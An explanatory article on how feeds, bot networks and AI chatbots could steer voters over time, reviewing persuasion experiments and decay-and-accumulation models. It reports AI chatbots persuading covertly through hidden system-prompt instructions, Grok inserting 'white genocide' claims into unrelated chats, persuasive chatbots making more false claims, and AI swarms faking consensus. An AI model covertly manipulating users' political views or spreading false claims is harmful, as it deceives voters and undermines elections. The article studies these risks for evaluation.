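# Sustained algorithmic influence on elections and how to evaluate AI persuasion risk

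## How sustained influence differs from a single persuasive message

Sustained algorithmic influence on elections is the use of software to steer what voters see, read and talk about over weeks or months. The software may be the ranking system behind a social media feed, a network of automated accounts, or an AI chatbot. This is a newer concern in the study of political persuasion, which developed around individual messages such as speeches, leaflets and television advertisements. Most experiments on AI persuasion still test one message or one conversation, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to months of exposure. The disagreement matters to election officials and to developers deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

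Two hypothetical voters, Ruth and Daniel, face a referendum on a new rail line. Ruth receives an email from the Yes campaign, written by a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). She reads it, finds one argument good and another silly, and deletes it. Daniel gets no email, but for two months the posts near the top of his feed tend to come from commuters stuck in traffic and people who like trains, while posts about the cost of the line appear further down, where he seldom scrolls. When he asks an AI assistant for help with his household budget, the reply mentions what the line would save him on petrol. All of these items may be true, and Daniel could not point to a time when anyone tried to persuade him.

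Over two months, Daniel had sustained exposure, which is repeated contact with content that a system chooses for a person and that pushes in one direction. Each contact, whether a post, an advertisement or a conversation, is a dose. Ruth has had one dose and Daniel perhaps dozens, most of them weaker than hers.

### Five differences

The plainest difference is repetition. Whatever the email does to Ruth's opinion starts to fade once she closes it, which researchers call decay. Daniel keeps getting messages, so a later one can renew an earlier effect before it has gone, or add to it, which is accumulation. Repetition also improves the odds that anything reaches him. If a relevant post has a one in ten chance of catching his eye in any given week, the chance over eight weeks is 57%. People may also come to trust an assistant they use every day more than a stranger's chatbot in a survey, a possibility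 that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) raise in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and tested by running their own chatbot for months. Repetition can also work against the persuader, since people tire of an argument or notice that they keep hearing it.

Software also selects what Daniel reads. A feed algorithm chooses and orders the posts each user sees, whereas the older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, hides some posts and moves others up. A chatbot makes comparable selections when it picks which sources to cite and which arguments to put first. Selection and ordering alone can therefore create a slant, even if a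 fact-checker would find nothing to correct in any post in Daniel's feed.

Sustained influence can also adapt to how people respond. A chatbot can answer Ruth's objection, which the email cannot, and one with a memory can return to that objection a week later. Feeds adapt more crudely, by showing more of whatever a user has liked, shared or lingered over. Software that adapts to hold Daniel's attention may carry no information about his opinion of the rail line, whereas a campaign that tests its messages with opinion polls adapts to what voters think of the line. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect that networks of AI-run accounts may run millions of small comparisons between messages and spread the most successful ones at machine speed. This is a projection, and the feedback such accounts can most easily collect is likes and replies,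 which are weak evidence that anyone's vote has changed.

Ruth can discount the message because she knows who wrote to her, but Daniel does not know there is anything to discount. A fake account hides who is speaking. A ranked feed has no speaker to hide, but users cannot see what it leaves out. For chatbots, researchers distinguish overt persuasion, in a conversation openly about the issue, from covert persuasion, inserted into other conversations without disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion by honest argument. It adds that experts disagree about where to draw the line between the two. Ranked feeds are hard to classify because most users know that software orders them, but few know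 how.

The need to avoid detection also limits how forcefully anyone can try to persuade. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it. Velez and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general, because a company that wants a larger effect has to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either makes the influence easier to detect.

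The fifth difference, a change in the voter's surroundings, can outlast the doses. If the algorithm shows Daniel three rail enthusiasts and he follows them, he will keep seeing their posts after he switches to the chronological feed. He may also talk about the line with his neighbours, who then form a view on it too. For this reason, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately in their experiment on X. An experiment that only switches it off could find no change in people whose surroundings the algorithm had already altered. Fake accounts can alter the surroundings more directly, by making a view look common. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus, and they expect it to sway people because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think.

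Each of the five also occurs outside feeds and chatbots. A speaker can adapt within a single conversation, an anonymous leaflet conceals its source, and a party that texts its supporters daily repeats its message openly. Daniel's case is unusual because all five operate together.

### Who controls the exposure

A platform's owner controls how the feed ranks posts. Because users supply the posts, the owner can, without writing anything, reach everyone who has the ranked feed switched on.

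A chatbot provider, the company that trains or runs an assistant, can change the model's training or its system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, and users normally do not see it. One undisclosed sentence in the system prompt would apply to every conversation on the service. But the provider still has to wait for a relevant conversation, because a user who asks for a lasagne recipe gives the assistant no natural way to bring up a rail line. Providers can also affect how other people use their models to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give them leverage even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

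An outside operator controls neither the ranking nor the assistant and works through fake accounts. This is how influence operations usually work. They are organised efforts to shift public opinion or behaviour, usually while hiding who is behind them. Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled amid allegations of one on TikTok. The degree of automation varies. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used the chatbot Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, which sped up the drafting but left people in charge. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such human-led campaigns and ordinary botnets from malicious AI swarms, in which many AI agents keep partly lasting identities, act on shared information and adjust their behaviour with some autonomy. Only a swarm would give an outside operator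 something close to the memory and adaptation that a chatbot provider already has.

An open political campaign identifies itself, but it can still use many of the other methods of sustained influence. It can repeat and target its messages, and according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, some campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. However, a campaign has to pay for most of its contacts, and voters can ignore it.

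These roles overlap. Elon Musk's companies run both X and Grok, and a campaign can hire an operator in secret.

A tilt can also arise without anyone intending it. If a platform ranks posts by likes and replies, and one party's supporters like and reply more, that party's posts will rise for everyone. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) treats engagement as one likely contributor to an imbalance between parties, alongside unknown factors related to party affiliation. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) gives a similar account of Twitter before its renaming, offering agitating posts and the attention of the platform's owner as alternatives to a built-in political preference. Bengio and colleagues warn that chatbots tuned to keep users engaged can likewise reinforce harmful beliefs without anyone having planned it. Daniel sees the same posts whether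 or not the tilt was intended, but the difference matters greatly for prevention, because an investigator who searches for secret instructions behind an unintended tilt will find none.

### Exposure rate times effect

How far any of this moves an electorate depends on two quantities:

population effect = exposure rate × effect on those reached

The exposure rate is the share of the target group that receives at least one dose. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take the idea from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. If 30% of voters receive a dose, and support among them rises by 6 percentage points as a result, support in the whole electorate rises by 1.8 points.

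The effect of sustained exposure depends on how many doses people get and how fast each one decays. Suppose each weekly dose adds 2 points and half of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. Eight weekly doses then leave an effect of about 4 points, and further weeks add almost nothing. If nine-tenths survives instead, the same eight doses leave about 11 points. Real doses may also differ in strength, since a familiar argument may lose force and a trusted source may gain it. A measurement taken minutes after one conversation doesn't capture decay, so it cannot establish the effect of two months of exposure.

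One also cannot multiply an effect measured in survey volunteers by an exposure rate from another source, because the people a message reaches differ from the people it misses. Velez and colleagues note that users who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. The exposure rate should be multiplied by the effect on the people the system reaches.

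Researchers have mostly studied how persuasive content is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a 2025 essay by Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, argues that this focus is too narrow because mass impact depends just as much on how many people see the content. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, predicts that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news even when AI use is widespread. That would limit exposure for campaigns and outside operators, which have to win attention first. It would limit a platform owner less, because the owner can reorder a feed that people already read.

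### How studies measure the two factors

In a survey experiment, researchers pay participants, randomly assign them to see a message or hold a conversation, and then ask them questions. Paying participants ensures exposure, so the study measures only the second factor. A field experiment is a randomised study of people using a product or living their lives as usual. For feeds, this can mean paying users to switch a setting, or reordering their real feeds with a browser extension, as in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Platforms can run much larger experiments. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) draws on one in which the company kept nearly two million active accounts on a chronological feed. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts to record what a platform recommends. This shows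 what a feed offers but can't measure persuasion, because the accounts have no opinions to change.

In a worked example based on the referendum, researchers recruit 2,000 voters, half of whom support the rail line, and randomly divide them into two equal groups. In the survey experiment, one group talks to a chatbot that argues for the line and the other chats about gardening. Afterwards, 560 people in the persuasion group support the line, compared with 500 in the gardening group, an effect of 6 percentage points.

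The researchers instead run an eight-week field experiment. One group of 1,000 people uses an assistant instructed to argue for the line whenever the subject comes up naturally, and another 1,000 use the same assistant without those instructions. The subject comes up for only 300 people in the persuasion group. If the argument works as well on them as before, it wins over 18 people, and the count is 518 against 500. The intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to the persuasive assistant, is 1.8 points. This average includes the 700 people for whom the subject never came up. Dividing it by the 30% who received the treatment gives the complier average causal effect, which is again 6 points. This is the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it.

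The two designs agree here because the example assumes it. If the field experiment had ended at 506 against 500, the intent-to-treat effect would be 0.6 points and the complier effect would be 2 points. Low exposure would then explain only part of the gap. The researchers would have to conclude that a passing remark in a chat about petrol persuades less than a conversation devoted to the subject, or that the people the remark reached were harder to persuade.

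The division assumes that assignment changes opinions only through the treatment, and that nobody gets the treatment because they were assigned to the comparison group. If some people in the comparison group hear the same arguments from their own assistant, the divisor is the difference in exposure between the groups, not the 30%. The division also treats a person who had one such conversation the same as a person who had ten. In a feed experiment, "receiving the treatment" usually means staying on the assigned feed, not seeing any particular post.

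Small effects also require large samples to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, chance will often move the difference between groups by 2 percentage points or more, so researchers might correctly report "no detectable effect" from the field experiment even though 18 people had changed their minds. Other things equal, detecting a 1.8-point effect takes about eleven times as many participants as detecting a 6-point effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

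Some researchers also calculate a persuasion rate, which counts only people who were not already on the persuader's side. *Blameocracy* (2025), a paper on political rhetoric, uses a formula from the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow that divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure, and then by the share of people not yet convinced. In the example, 150 of the exposed voters did not already support the line and 18 of them were converted, so the persuasion rate is 12%. The same 18 conversions can be reported as 1.8%, 6% or 12%, depending on the denominator.

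Units cause similar trouble. Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. For a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, one SD is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 6 points is 0.12 SD. On a 0–100 agreement scale where answers have an SD of 30, a shift of 6 points is 0.2 SD. Many papers also call that second shift "6 percentage points", although it is a change in average agreement, not in the share of people who would vote Yes. Average agreement can rise by 6 points because everyone likes the rail line a little more, even if nobody changes their vote.

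## What one conversation with an AI does to a voter's views

Estimates of how far a single chatbot conversation shifts a person's opinion, measured minutes later on a 0–100 scale, range from about 2 points to more than 15.

### Candidates and a ballot measure

Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments during three national campaigns on how a conversation with a chatbot affects voters' views, and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 citizens rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and explained it in writing. Each then spent about six minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, picked at random. The researchers gave the chatbot the person's stated preference and instructed it to be respectful and keep to facts. Participants knew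 it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her. Likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved less towards him, but published accounts disagree about how much. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University article, gives 1.51 points, while study co-author Gabriela Czarnek gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly.

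The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election and with 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. In both countries the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. The largest shifts came in a test of about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, gives a figure of nearly 15 among sceptics and notes that the measure divided voters less along party lines than the presidential race did. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. A chatbot may therefore move people most on questions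 they have thought about least, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

A shift of 4 points on this scale seldom changes a vote. Political scientist Lisa Argyle, who was not involved in the research, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own. Still, about one in 25 people in the US and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported changing their voting intention, according to senior author David Rand in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

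Waldron describes the pro-Harris chatbot's effect as roughly four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That implies about one point per advertisement, so the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about one and a half to two and a half times that of an advertisement. On policy questions, professionally made videos typically shift opinion by about 4.5 points, a third to a half of the shift the Massachusetts chatbots achieved. Chats also take longer than advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared chatbots with filmed human advocates, the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while conversations could last up to 500 seconds. Such comparisons can't show how much of the chatbots' advantage comes from conversation and how much from the extra time.

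The chatbots persuaded largely by citing facts. When Lin and colleagues stopped them from doing so, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, add that the team analysed 27 rhetorical strategies and found factual information to be one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. (A chatbot that may not cite evidence probably also argues less fluently, so the Canadian and Polish figures may overstate what the facts themselves contributed.)

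Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones, and the pro-Trump chatbot was especially inaccurate. Petrova reports that this happened with every AI model the researchers used, and gives the example of a chatbot crediting economic figures to the wrong administration. The researchers had an AI model check the claims, then validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople. The cause is less certain, but Czarnek suggests that the models reproduce an imbalance in what people post online. Earlier research found that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content there.

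### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Lin and Rand also worked on a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much different features of a chatbot contribute to these shifts. The experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, agreement with the chatbot's side ended up 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

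| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-source chatbots) | 2.32 |
| The same method (companies' own chatbots) | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
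| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Each additional factual claim | 0.30 |

The figure for computation, a measure of a model's scale, comes from a line fitted through 17 models. The trend held among open-source models that the researchers had given identical post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Among models post-trained by the companies that made them, scale did not reliably predict persuasiveness. GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in scale and to differ in their post-training. According to the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.19 points, less than OpenAI's changes between those two versions added. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and extending the line to current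 ones would be a guess.

For the reply-picking method, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the other person's views. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone willing to do some training can therefore get persuasive AI even if a company restricts its own large models. A simpler method, training the models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, added almost nothing.

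The most persuasive of eight prompts told the chatbot to present facts and evidence, and produced an average effect of 10.6 points. Two techniques that human campaigners regard well did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of this. Claim counts accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and for 75% among the companies' models. But the correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion across prompts has a wide uncertainty interval, from 0.05 to 0.99. A prompt that asks for more facts also changes the tone and structure of the argument. The 0.30 points per claim is therefore better read as a pattern across conditions than as the effect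 of adding one fact.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the facts prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, against 78% with other prompts. In Science News, Rand attributed the drop to chatbots running out of good facts when asked for very many. The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

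To estimate the features' combined effect, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

### Signing petitions and giving money

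In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation can get people to act, which takes more effort than moving a slider on a survey. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, participants talked to a chatbot about a real petition, on subjects ranging from electoral reform to the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants to sign without revealing that it was trying to. A control group discussed neutral subjects such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign.

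The conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and prompts designed to produce action. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus. A test of effort, in which people clicked repeatedly to raise money, gave a weaker result that depended on one petition about child poverty.

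The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, neither figure rules out a moderate correlation. The facts prompt provides more direct evidence, because it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for winning signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for winning signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points, let the chatbot choose among all the techniques, which included asking people to plan when and how they would act.

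Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Campaigners treat these as separate tasks, persuasion and mobilisation. An experiment that measures only how much committed supporters like their candidate could find almost no effect, even if the conversation made them more likely to act on their support.

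Signing a petition is very different from voting. The participants acted minutes after the conversation, on a website one step away, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions as relatively low-cost. A voter persuaded by a chatbot in September has to remember and still care when the election comes in November.

### Tailoring the message to the person

Lin's chatbots had information about each participant before the conversation began, and a common fear is that AI will find the argument each voter is most vulnerable to. Campaigns call this microtargeting, which Francesco Salvi and colleagues define in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* as making messages more persuasive by tailoring them to an individual or a group. They point out that it depends on the disputed assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message.

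The rail referendum shows why the assumption matters. Suppose one argument for the line moves commuters by 5 points and pensioners by 3, and another moves commuters by 3 and pensioners by 4. If the groups are equally large, sending everyone the first argument gains 4 points on average, while sending each group its best argument gains 4.5. If the first argument were the best for both groups, tailoring would gain nothing.

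Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored and generic messages. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one on immigration and one on politics in schools, each with more than 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing opinions. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 wrote after receiving their answers to background questions, such as their age, religion, income and party. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which also had their background information. It argued its case with one group and asked the other questions meant to help people persuade themselves. The control groups read or talked about board games.

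The treatments mostly moved opinions by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 points, and the self-persuasion conversations were often the weakest. The researchers had predicted that tailored messages would persuade more than the generic one, and that conversation would persuade more than both. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more.

These results conflict with the British ones less than they appear to. A 0.43-point gain from tailoring would have been far too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. In the UK, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For effects of 2.5 to 4 points, the same percentage advantage is only 1 to 2 points, which is also around or below what the American experiments could detect.

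Researchers who found gains from tailoring often meant something different by it. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested messages in advance and used machine learning to select those that worked best on particular demographic groups. Sandra Matz and colleagues had a language model write messages for psychological profiles, such as personality types. Salvi and colleagues came closest to what Argyle's team did by giving GPT-4 personal details about each person, but they had it debate that person live. Argyle and colleagues say the Matz and Salvi studies found significant benefits, but they also cite a study by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts that found little gain from messages tailored by a language model.

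The definitions differ most in how the persuader learns what works on whom. Tappin's method uses people's measured reactions, while Argyle's has GPT-4 guess from a list of characteristics. GPT-4 may guess badly even if a better-matched argument exists. The British study tried both approaches. In one version, the chatbot received the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. In another, the reply-picking model had learned from earlier participants' reactions and also had details such as age, party and trust in AI. Tailoring added no more than a point in any version. However, the reply-picking model chose only among drafts written under the same prompt, so it could not switch a participant from, say, statistics to storytelling. The untailored chatbots could also respond to what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing about someone before the conversation starts.

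The larger experiments provide little evidence that microtargeting is persuasive in a single conversation where the AI knows someone's demographics and stated opinions, although Salvi and colleagues write that most scholars accept its persuasive power. None of these experiments tested an assistant that learns over months which arguments a particular person responds to.

### What a paid survey guarantees

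Researchers arranged the conversations in all of these experiments. Participants in the petition study earned about £12 an hour, and Argyle's team did not let people leave a conversation before the sixth turn. In the 2025 British study, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many evidently found the discussion worth having. However, they had already set aside time for a study and passed a short writing test to enter it. Fewer than 4% dropped out after being assigned to a condition.

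The researchers also chose the subject of the conversation, whereas in ordinary use politics may come up only in passing. In Science News, Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. We can't infer the effect of a remark like that from the effect of a six-minute argument about her policies.

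Surveys also hold people's attention in a way that campaigns cannot, so they may overstate a chatbot's effect. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. On the other hand, Lin's participants may have been harder to persuade because they knew what the chatbot was trying to do and could be on their guard. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think the chatbot is biased. A chatbot that hid its aim might therefore persuade people more per conversation than Lin's did, if they did not notice.

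Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Smithsonian magazine, expects that it will be very hard to get people outside experiments to engage with such chatbots at all. That would keep the exposure rate low, however persuasive the conversations were.

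## Whether repeated exposure adds up or fades

Even if voters did keep returning to a persuasive chatbot, the effects of their conversations might not add up. This is a separate question from how quickly each effect fades. Daniel might remember the first argument for the rail line for a year but not be persuaded any further by seven more like it. Or each post might raise his support a little for only a few days, so that his support stays high only while he keeps seeing new posts.

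### The simplest model

Suppose that every weekly dose has the same immediate effect, b, and that a constant share of the effect, r, survives each week. Right after the eighth dose, the newest dose contributes b, the one before it contributes br, the one before that br², and so on back to the first, which contributes br⁷. For n weekly doses the sum is

total effect = b(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

This formula gives the earlier totals of about 4 and 11 points for eight weekly doses of 2 points. As the weekly doses continue, the total approaches b/(1 − r), where each new dose only replaces what has faded since the last one. Once the doses stop, the total falls to r times its previous value each week.

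Researchers can estimate r by questioning the same people again later. The longest such follow-up for AI conversations comes from the June 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy, then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or AI persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

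The AI beat every group, by 4.6 points over the debaters and up to 8.2 points over the ordinary participants. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap. The debaters matched it only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In a separate experiment on giving to Save the Children, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

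Most of this had worn off by September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the policy experiments answered the same questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The donors got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

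If the AI's effect shrank by the same share every week, these figures imply that r is about 0.957. Eight weekly doses would then add up to 6.9b, where b is the effect of one dose, compared with 1.4b if r were 0.3.

The effect probably did not fade at a constant rate, however. In their larger 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. That implies a weekly r of about 0.8, which would leave almost nothing after ten months. The two studies used different chatbots and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears in the first few weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer. The effects of news articles can follow a similar pattern. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which an effect fell by half over ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

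| Share surviving each week (r) | Right after the eighth dose | Four weeks after the eighth dose | Limit with endless weekly doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4b | 0.01b | 1.4b |
| 0.8 | 4.2b | 1.7b | 5b |
| 0.957 | 6.9b | 5.8b | 23b |

A curve with two parts can match both follow-ups. If 15% of each dose's effect never faded and the rest lost a quarter of its strength every week, about 39% of the effect would survive a month and 15% would survive ten months. Eight weekly doses would add up to 4.3b, much closer to the estimate based on one month than to the one based on ten. Because the lasting parts would keep accumulating, a year of weekly doses would reach about 11b. The ten-month result is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of an eight-week campaign, but it could matter a great deal for an assistant that people use for years.

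How long a chatbot's influence lasts also depends on the subject. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or talked about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants feel warmer towards them, but most of this effect was gone a week later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by contrast, a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks. One plausible reason is that Democrats hear unflattering things about Republicans every day, while few people hear the other side of a moral dilemma in the week after an experiment. If so, a chatbot's effect on opinions about candidates should fade quickly during a campaign, when voters keep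 hearing arguments from both sides.

Changes to a person's surroundings can also make an effect last. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off did not undo its political effect.

All of these totals assume additivity, meaning that the eighth dose has as much effect on a person as the first. This assumption cannot hold for large doses. Multiplying the AI's 12.9 points by 6.9 gives a shift of 89 points, and on a 0–100 scale only people who started at 11 or below could move that far. The assumption might hold for small doses, but only experiments that give people more than one dose can test it.

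### Two articles, a week apart

Baum and colleagues tried to measure both how persuasion fades and how it adds up. In November 2017 they recruited about 7,400 Americans for a survey in three waves, a week apart. In the first two waves, participants read a short article with Fox News branding that opposed legalising marijuana, one with MSNBC branding that supported it, or one about grocery shopping. The researchers assigned some people an article and let others choose. About 4,500 people completed the third wave, which contained only questions.

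To study decay, the researchers looked at people who were randomly assigned their first article and chose their second. Immediately after reading the first, the Fox group was about 0.13 SD more conservative on marijuana than the grocery group, with an uncertainty interval that just included zero. The gap was about the same a week later and 0.21 SD the week after that. The MSNBC article had no clear effect in any wave. Baum and colleagues note that recent research rarely finds a "sleeper effect", in which a message's influence grows over time. The increase is more likely due to chance, since the intervals overlap heavily. The second article also makes the increase harder to interpret, although the first article had not noticeably changed which one people chose.

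Two further experiments, in July 2021, showed people media about breaking up large technology companies once and questioned them again a week later. One used pairs of articles and the other used video clips. Participants picked which of nine companies the government should break up. The MSNBC video raised the average number of companies picked by 0.49, and the effect was still 0.23 after a week. The Fox video lowered the average by 0.31, but after a week the effect was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The MSNBC articles had an effect of 0.17 at first and 0.24 a week later, while the effect of the Fox articles shrank from 0.21 to almost nothing.

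These results are evidence that a few minutes of partisan media can change some people's answers for at least a week. They are far too noisy to estimate r, which comes out as 0.47, 0.37, 1.4 and roughly zero in the four comparisons. Many participants also dropped out between waves, including more than three-fifths of those in the article experiment, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on what people had read or seen.

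The test of accumulation was even noisier. Among people whose articles the researchers had assigned in both waves, it compared those who got the same partisan article twice with those who got an article about groceries first and the partisan one second. Getting the partisan article twice did not have a reliably larger effect than getting it once. But the 1,192 people were split among nine combinations of articles, with no more than 148 in any one. For Fox, the interval for the effect of two articles ran from about -5 to 5.7 times the effect of one. The results are therefore consistent with the second article doubling the effect, adding nothing or reversing it.

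Baum and colleagues then calculated how many participants an adequate experiment would need. Even if the second dose worked as well as the first, repeating their design for Fox would take about 36,400 people, and a simpler version with one outlet and three groups would take about 12,100. They expect the second dose to work less well, which would require more people. They conclude that experiments of this kind have nearly reached the limit of what they can show about accumulation.

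That conclusion applies to doses as weak as a news article. Testing a dose three times as strong as the Fox article would take only about a ninth as many people, roughly 1,350 in the stripped-down design. The AI conversations in the June 2026 study were probably at least that strong. An experiment that repeats such conversations is quite feasible, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for one.

### Three doses in one sitting

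The most dramatic evidence that exposure adds up comes from *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025). Its experiments used imitations of Google, X and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and involved 1,488 American voters who were undecided about the candidates. In each experiment, some groups received content favouring one candidate and a comparison group received balanced content.

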